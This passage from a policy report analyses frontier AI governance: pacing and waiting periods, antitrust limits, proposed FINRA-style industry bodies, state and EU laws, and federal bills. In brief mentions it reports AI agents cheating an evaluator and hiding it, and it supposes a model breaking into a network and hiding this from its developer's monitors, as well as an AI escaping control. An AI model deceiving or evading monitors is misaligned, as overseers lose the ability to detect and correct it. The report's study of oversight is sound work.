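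The delay also did not affect existing products. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its pause on general releases, which is meant to last until it can better detect misuse, could cost it more in sales than postponing a training run would.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

Häggström calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by a total of 84 days.

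Even that may be too generous, because researchers can use an older model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Both are far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

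If a company finishes a new generation of models every four months and its researchers must wait 60 days to use each one, they work with the previous generation about half the time. With a 14-day wait, they do so only about an eighth of the time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore suggests a much longer limit, under which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Researchers in this example would then always work two or three generations behind. The project adds that this would delay the point at which AI could sabotage research and align the next model to itself.

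The estimate of 126 days comes from a single model of AI progress, and nobody knows how much research speeds up as AI improves. But if the previous AI system is nearly as useful as the new one, a short wait can have only a small effect.

### What to measure and who would check

An agreement on pace needs a measure that every company accepts. Computing power is the easiest to define, but a cap on it would not stop companies from using better algorithms to build stronger models. Amodei prefers capability thresholds. The AI Futures Project suggests a single score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ideally, some tests would be private so that companies could not train for them.

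OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to Anews, the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Reece notes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how far it gets ahead of people.

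OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. For example, a model that always assigned the correct continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

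Measuring perplexity takes little compute and gives a precise result, but a company could lower its score by training on the test text, so an outsider would have to keep that text secret. Perplexity may also fail to reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

Verifying a waiting period would be harder than verifying whether a large training run had started. A training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, but to verify a waiting period, an evaluator would have to know which model each researcher used, and why. If an engineer used a new model to speed up the software that monitors agents, and the same change made training faster, the company could call this safety work. An evaluator would need the company's code and internal records to judge that claim.

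Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking, and the AI Futures Project suggests letting third parties test internal models. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that, in the longer term, the government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. That could eventually reduce the need to trust a company's own records, but an agreement made now would have to rely mostly on people to do the checking.

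### What antitrust law allows

OpenAI argues for common standards partly because its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output, and they weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. A promise between rivals to delay better products could look like a restriction on output.

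Good intentions do not by themselves make an agreement among competitors lawful under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition might lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers over an alleged conspiracy to hold back pollution-control technology, and the carmakers settled.

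Under antitrust law, a company can still decide on its own to slow down, and companies can jointly lobby for a law that slows them all. They can usually also exchange safety research and information about attacks, as long as they don't share prices or product plans. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

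That waiver would matter most for limits on pace, and Amodei had these problems in mind when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". The government could offer several kinds of relief:

- The Justice Department could issue a business review letter stating that it does not intend to challenge a proposed agreement. Customers and rivals could still sue, and could claim three times their losses.
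- The president could use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-approved voluntary agreement. The agreement would have to serve national defence.
- Congress could pass an exemption for specified safety agreements, with a public agency reviewing them.
- Congress could also impose the limit itself, so that companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

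Alaga and Schuett suggest another route, in which each company makes a separate agreement with the same third party. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. It might not, because courts can treat separate contracts as a single conspiracy if the competitors knowingly used the intermediary to coordinate. The companies would be safer if a public agency approved the terms.

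### Whether pacing serves Anthropic

Some critics think Amodei wants to slow his competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, argues that the rules would help large American companies keep out foreign and open models, and would put Anthropic's associates in charge of auditing everyone else. The AI safety field is small and does have close ties to Anthropic, though METR has criticised the company despite these ties.

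Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules. Amodei partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies, but how many are exempt will depend on how a frontier model is defined. Hot Air published a claim that Anthropic circulated draft legislation with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>.

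The proposal could also harm Anthropic considerably. A waiting period hurts a developer more if it relies heavily on AI for its research, and Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Whatever Amodei's motives, a rule written by Congress would be easier to defend against the charge of self-interest if Anthropic's competitors and independent experts had helped draft it.

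### Limits between countries

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Hot Air argues that the lead is smaller, citing the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

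Amodei's answer is to keep China further behind. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. The government has already moved in this direction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that sells more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

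These controls could provide more time, but they make China less likely to cooperate. Hot Air reports that after Amodei's September essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China seems to share some of the underlying concern, since its AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement.

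During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, the hotline could help the US government explain that it had not ordered the attack. But a hotline doesn't limit training in either country or let either check how fast the other is advancing.

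In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that an agreement with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

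Gould and Bostock's estimate weakens the claim that Amodei's waiting period would give China the lead, since a delay of 126 days is shorter than even a six-month lead. But the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research would use up the whole lead, unless export controls slowed China by about as much or China agreed to slow down too.

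## Industry bodies supervised by government

Congress could create a supervised self-regulatory organisation through which competing AI developers could agree on common limits without breaking antitrust law. This is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, supervised by a public agency that can review or change those rules. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that oversees securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

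Two proposals from 2026 would adapt FINRA to frontier AI. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published in April on the legal website Lawfare, Harvard Law School student Mark Thomas calls for Congress to create the body and make membership compulsory from the start. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary reviews and making them mandatory later.

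### How FINRA works

A firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities for customers in the United States. Public companies can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a broker that dislikes a FINRA rule can only lobby against it or leave the business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees support a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

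FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and how firms supervise their staff. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff inspect members and investigate suspected violations. If they bring a case and win, the penalty can be a fine, repayment to customers, suspension or permanent expulsion. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case, so it may still punish a firm that FINRA treats leniently.

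### How the two AI proposals compare

Thomas copies most of this structure. Hassabis takes less from FINRA than the comparison suggests, and his short essay does not cover discipline or appeals.

| Feature | FINRA | Thomas's proposal | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Compulsory for AI companies above set levels, for example of computing power, revenue or research spending | Voluntary at first; later, any developer releasing a frontier model in the US would need to pass its tests |
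| Board | Independent majority | One seat per member, plus independent directors approved by a new federal agency | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
| Funding | Industry fees | Industry fees | Mostly industry |
| Rule-making | FINRA, subject to the SEC | The body, subject to the new agency | The body sets tests and thresholds; federal approval not specified |
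| Inspection | Examinations and investigations | Safety tests and audits | Tests before release, some run with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, expulsion | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | Exclusion from the US market once tests are mandatory |
| Appeals | FINRA, SEC, federal court | The agency has the final say, subject to the courts | Not specified |

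Thomas limits the body to catastrophic risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. The body Hassabis proposes would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. It could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say who would decide that.

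### From voluntary to mandatory review

At first, developers would share models with Hassabis's body up to 30 days before release. President Trump's June order on cyber testing has the same window, but the body's tests would cover more dangers. Mandatory review could "quickly follow" once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass the review before its developer could release it in the United States.

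Hassabis sets no standard for "effective and robust" and does not say who would decide when the protocol has met it. If the body decided, it would be judging its own tests, and the companies paying for it might prefer the voluntary stage to last. A public agency would be more independent but would need the expertise to judge the tests. Either way, making review compulsory for every developer would almost certainly require an act of Congress. The founding law could specify what would count as proof, such as the tests finding dangerous abilities that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

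Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey were among those who endorsed the idea. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Hassabis's main rivals agreed on outside testing but favoured different institutions. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

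The White House considered a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled. The administration signed the voluntary Accord in September instead. By late November, Congress had enacted none of the pending bills that would impose mandatory requirements, according to lawyer Jonathan Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

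### What the Frontier Model Forum can and can't do

The agency Thomas proposes would give the job to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum helps its members coordinate risk management, publishes guidance on safety practices and lets companies share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Thomas writes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it.

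The Forum has no legal authority over its members, and no public agency supervises it. It can't demand a member's test results, suspend a model or make xAI join. A member that disliked a strict rule could leave. To become a self-regulatory organisation, the Forum would need these powers from Congress. It would also need a new board, since it would have to punish the companies that created it.

### One rule from proposal to penalty

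Suppose the new body wants to require at least 30 days of pre-release testing for any model that scores above 60 out of 100 on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. These details are invented, but the procedure follows Thomas.

In January, a technical committee drafts the rule with help from safety researchers lent by member companies. The board approves it in February and sends it to the supervising agency, which asks for public comments. Startups object that a threshold of 60 would cover models well behind the frontier. The agency raises the threshold to 70 and approves the rule in June.

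By September, every new model scores above 90, so the test no longer shows which ones are more dangerous. The body uses the fast procedure for minor changes to replace it with a harder version. The new test applies immediately, and the agency has 60 days to suspend it.

In November, a member releases a model after only 12 days of testing. The body suspends the model, investigates and fines the company $400 million. The company appeals within the body, then to the agency and then to a federal court. If the body had done nothing, the agency could have sued to suspend the model.

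If releasing the model 18 days early earned the company $600 million, it still comes out $200 million ahead. The fine therefore has to exceed the likely gain by enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. Appeals could take longer than the model stays in use, so the early suspension may matter more than the final judgment. Early suspension would also carry the greatest constitutional risk for the body.

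### The Alpine Securities case

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage it accused of charging customers unreasonable fees, through a fast-track process that would have put the company out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. Alpine sued and, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it government power without enough oversight, which the private nondelegation doctrine forbids. If FINRA is instead part of the government, Alpine argued, its hearing officers hold their positions unlawfully because nobody appointed them as the Constitution requires.

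In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) stresses that the ruling was narrow. The majority did not decide whether FINRA's officers needed a constitutional appointment, although one judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped FINRA from exercising enforcement powers at all. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would close Alpine's business, which the SEC could not later undo, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The court said a review after expulsion would be "largely academic" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, 2024).

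FINRA has mostly prevailed in court since. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which the law firm Carlton Fields calls a significant victory for FINRA, at least for now. In April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims in the trial court, including its claim that it was entitled to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she ruled the jury claim belonged in an appeals court. AltsWire reports that she held FINRA is a private body and "subordinate to the SEC". Alpine will appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

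Another brokerage, Boustead Securities, has filed a similar suit in Delaware. According to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026), Boustead argues that a public complaint from FINRA can cut a firm off from the market before the SEC acts.

For AI, the safest reading is that a private body can investigate, fine and recommend a ban, but a public agency must be able to review the most severe penalties before they take effect. Thomas accounts for this by giving the agency the final say over rules and enforcement. A short suspension of one model would probably be easier to defend than a ban on a company, because the agency could reverse a suspension. But a startup with a single product might not survive a month's suspension. Congress could let the body suspend a model for a few days and require the agency to confirm or cancel the order before it expires.

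The agency would have to do more than approve whatever the industry sent it. Howell's decision relied on the SEC's control over FINRA, and an agency without its own experts could not exercise similar control over an AI body. Government would therefore still have to hire some specialists, though fewer than it would without a supervised body.

### Capture in a body with few members

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows how an industry body can fail to police its members. In 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. The SEC later criticised the association for failing to enforce its rules and, Thomas notes, required it to have more diverse boards, including seats for the public.

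An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker. If every member had a seat, the board would need at least 13 independent directors for an independent majority. Some of those directors might hope to work for a member later or have investments in the industry. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn of such conflicts of interest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. FINRA's critics use the term "composition drift" for the way conflicts among the public's representatives gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

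They also compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. They propose that only funds from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Neither Thomas nor Hassabis includes this separation, though either could adopt it.

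Thomas accepts that capture is a danger but argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A self-regulatory organisation would at least make them argue for their preferred rules in public. He also thinks a small membership would help, because a supervising agency could watch every frontier developer closely, whereas the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers.

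That reply is more convincing about detecting violations than about punishing them. If FINRA expels a small broker, the broker's customers can move to another. If an AI body banned one of four or five leading developers, hospitals, banks and government departments might lose systems they relied on. Knowing this, the developer could doubt that the body would ever use its strongest penalty, much like the television station in Braithwaite's example.

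A single testing body would also become a prime target for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because it would have access to every developer's models before release.

### Incumbents and open-weight models

Established developers have the lawyers and security teams to handle complex rules, while startups and open-source developers would find them much harder to meet. Thomas thinks this matters less in AI than in finance, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add relatively little. Hassabis's proposal would exempt any model below the frontier.

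In Hassabis's plan, the body itself sets the threshold for the exemption and regularly updates it. Companies on its board could favour a low threshold that burdened challengers, or a high one that exempted some of their own products. A threshold that nobody updated would also cover more and more small companies as technology improved. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, partly because developers now change their models almost weekly. Regulating companies would also cover models they use only internally, which Hassabis's review before release could miss.

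Open-weight models are harder to regulate, whatever the threshold. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run copies, and the developer often cannot monitor how people use them. Ball notes that users can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. If the body suspended an open-weight model a week after release, it could stop the developer and American cloud companies from offering it, but it could not recall the copies already on people's own computers. The test before release would therefore be the body's last good chance to prevent harm.

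Hassabis says the framework could apply to open models and to models from any country. A foreign developer that published its weights online could still ignore the tests, and Americans could download the model. The body's only real influence over such a developer would be through the developer's access to paying US customers. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their additional risks, but said this could change for later models. A body dominated by companies that sell closed models would not judge those benefits and risks neutrally, which is one reason to give open-source developers votes on the board.

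### Expertise and speed

Supporters' best argument for an industry body is that it could hire people whom government struggles to attract. Member fees would let it pay market salaries, and companies could lend it staff who understand how they train and test models. Thomas says the SEC has repeatedly compared its self-regulatory organisations with other designs and concluded that the organisations' expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh their weaknesses. This evidence is useful, but the SEC was assessing a system it helps run.

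Hassabis addresses the conflict of interest more directly than Thomas. Under his proposal, developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. FINRA's fast procedure for minor changes suggests that a private body could keep up this pace without waiting for Congress.

Writing rules faster does not help if nobody knows what to measure. Nguyen and colleagues argue that researchers have no settled way to assess frontier models. An industry body could bring the right people together to work on that problem, but paying them well would not guarantee a reliable test by the time the review became mandatory.

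### Competing private supervisors

Some proposals replace the single industry body with several private supervisors that compete for developers' business. In one version, known as regulatory markets, the government sets standards and licenses private auditors, and a developer needs an auditor's approval before it can release a model. Thomas objects that the government would have to repeat the auditors' tests to know whether they were any good. The government could instead check a random sample of the tests, as tax authorities do with returns, though it would still need staff capable of running them.

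Ball's version is voluntary. The government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a higher standard of care. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) over a customer's misuse of its model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital would find it harder to sue the developer, even though the hospital had not agreed to the arrangement.

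The value of this protection depends on how much developers fear such lawsuits. Suppose certification costs $30 million a year and protects a company from a possible $1 billion judgment. If the company puts the yearly chance of that judgment at 2%, the protection is worth $20 million a year, less than certification costs. At 5% it is worth $50 million, and the company should join. A catastrophe could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, so the fear of lawsuits would give it too little reason to prevent the worst cases.

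Ball wants several supervisors because nobody yet knows which approach works best. Competition between them could show which does, but it could also reward whichever supervisor required the least of companies. Thomas describes a proposed safeguard: if one company failed seriously, its supervisor could lose its authorisation and every other member could lose its legal protection. Members would then want strict rules for one another. He doubts that this would work for a specialised supervisor with only a few members, because they would lose less if it closed.

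A single compulsory body prevents this shopping around, but a mistake in its rules would affect every developer. The choice depends partly on whether the greater danger is bad tests, which competition might improve, or a race to release models, which only compulsory rules can restrain. In frontier AI the race seems more urgent, and a voluntary scheme would leave out any developer that preferred speed to legal protection.

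### What California enacted

California considered giving AI developers legal protection in exchange for certification, but removed most of that protection before passing the law. An early draft of Senate Bill 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final text, published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

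CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill together with Assembly Bill 1405. Both laws date from 9 September, before the White House Accord, according to the legislative record, though Crowell & Moring date California's process for validating auditors to October.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating "independent verification organisations" that assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may accept normal fees from the companies they assess, but no payment may depend on the result. They must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It will also need a procedure for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or loses its independence.

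No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. The law creates licensed private assessors but does not compel developers to use them, as regulatory markets would, or give developers the legal protection that Ball proposes. A developer might still want a designated assessor to reassure customers or to satisfy another state's audit requirement.

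AB 1405 is stricter, but its duties fall on auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the agency must set up by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out an audit of AI controls needed to comply with state law. Auditors must avoid financial ties that would impair their judgement and may not punish employees for protected whistleblowing. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

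An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The law is also narrower than its title suggests. It may not cover an evaluator who studies whether a model deceives its developers if the work is unrelated to compliance with a California statute.

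## Laws that take effect in stages

A staged law turns voluntary practice into legal duty one step at a time. Disclosure usually comes first, because it requires the least of government. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, for example, give officials until 2028 and 2029 to organise the private assessors and auditors that later steps would need.

Legislators may also not know at first what to require. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly how the dangers of AI would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, hoping the information would help legislators write more precise rules later. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. Waiting is also risky, because a technology's effects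 often become clear only when they are no longer easy to manage.

### What each step requires of the state

| Step | What the developer must do | What the state needs | Enacted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Lawyers and experts who can compare a company's statements with its conduct | California's SB 53 |
| Incident reporting | Tell officials about serious failures by a deadline | A clear definition, a secure channel and staff who can judge a report quickly | New York's RAISE Act |
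| Independent audit | Hire an outsider to check its practices | Standards for auditors, and a way to remove bad ones | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 |
| Required testing | Submit models to tests that the government runs or oversees | Reliable tests, specialists and secure computing facilities | None in the United States |
| Power to block | Obey an order to delay, restrict or withdraw a model | A legal threshold, an appeal process and a way to verify compliance | The EU's AI Act, after release |

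Disclosure is quick to introduce because companies and states have already produced templates, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The developer still writes the report and chooses what to redact, so she recommends that a regulator receive an unredacted copy and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

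Incident reporting depends on defining an incident, which can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

Governments often license private auditors because there are too many companies for officials to assess. Khan doubts that this applies to AI, which has roughly five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, which might be faster to organise and would avoid having companies pay their own auditors. Required testing is the harder problem, because there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself.

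### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

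A developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, or write it loosely from the start. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

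New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban and closely follows California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large ones must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois then added annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. None of the three states tests models itself or approves them before release.

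### One developer in 2027 and 2028

Suppose an American developer earns $20 billion a year, trains models above the threshold, sells them in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Duty | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California and, from that day, New York; the EU also receives a copy | Same |
| Report on each new model | Public report by release; fuller report to the EU's AI Office | Same |
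| Report risks from internal use | Summary to California every three months | Same |
| Report serious incidents | 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California, 2 to 15 days in the EU depending on the harm | Same |
| Hire an independent auditor | No state requires it | Illinois requires it every year |
| Get approval before release | Not required | Not required |

Suppose a company discovers on 4 January 2027 that one of its released models has broken into another firm's network and hidden this from the company's monitors. If the event meets each jurisdiction's definition of a reportable incident, the company must notify New York by 7 January, the EU by 9 January (the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) and California by 19 January.

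The break-in may not meet the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53. The law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The company would have to report the break-in only if the model's deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The same question would arise over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator.

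For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue. A repeat violation in New York can cost it $3 million. The EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million, which gives the company much more reason to comply.

### The European sequence

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. For models that were already on the market when the duties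 began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to formal technical standards. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have complied, but standards take years to write. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, for use until the standards are ready. The code's safety chapter requires a company to write a framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, and in many cases let outside evaluators test the model.

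Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The Commission mainly checks whether companies that signed the Code follow it, and may reduce a fine because they committed to it. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented everything in the first year. A company that did not sign has to prove compliance some other way, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties as OpenAI, which did, but a less predictable way of showing that it meets them.

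On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines will probably come slowly, because the Commission must first send a company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. An AI developer could replace a model several times in two years, so demands for documents and early evaluations may matter more than fines.

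### The federal proposals of June 2026

Three proposals for a US federal law appeared within about a week in June 2026. They agree on disclosure and outside checks but differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes turning the common parts of the three state laws into a federal law, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already runs voluntary tests of models, a permanent institution. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The proposed incident reports cover only deployed models, so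 they could miss an attack by agents in an internal test. OpenAI would address internal use through periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI certifies.

Amodei compares AI to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval. He would require independent tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release, subject to protections against political favouritism. His later principles, from November, would also let the government block training and internal use.

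Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would get $300 million over three years. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop models. Both this ban and the new federal duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

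The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its authors therefore split it up. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give larger developers more duties. Every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to report on new models and serious incidents. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it.

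At $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a developer would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was good enough, which auditors under the White House Accord do not have to do. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier would have to estimate benefits as well as risks, so the developer would have many grounds to dispute its judgment.

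At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge them. Later regulations would determine when a correction became compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

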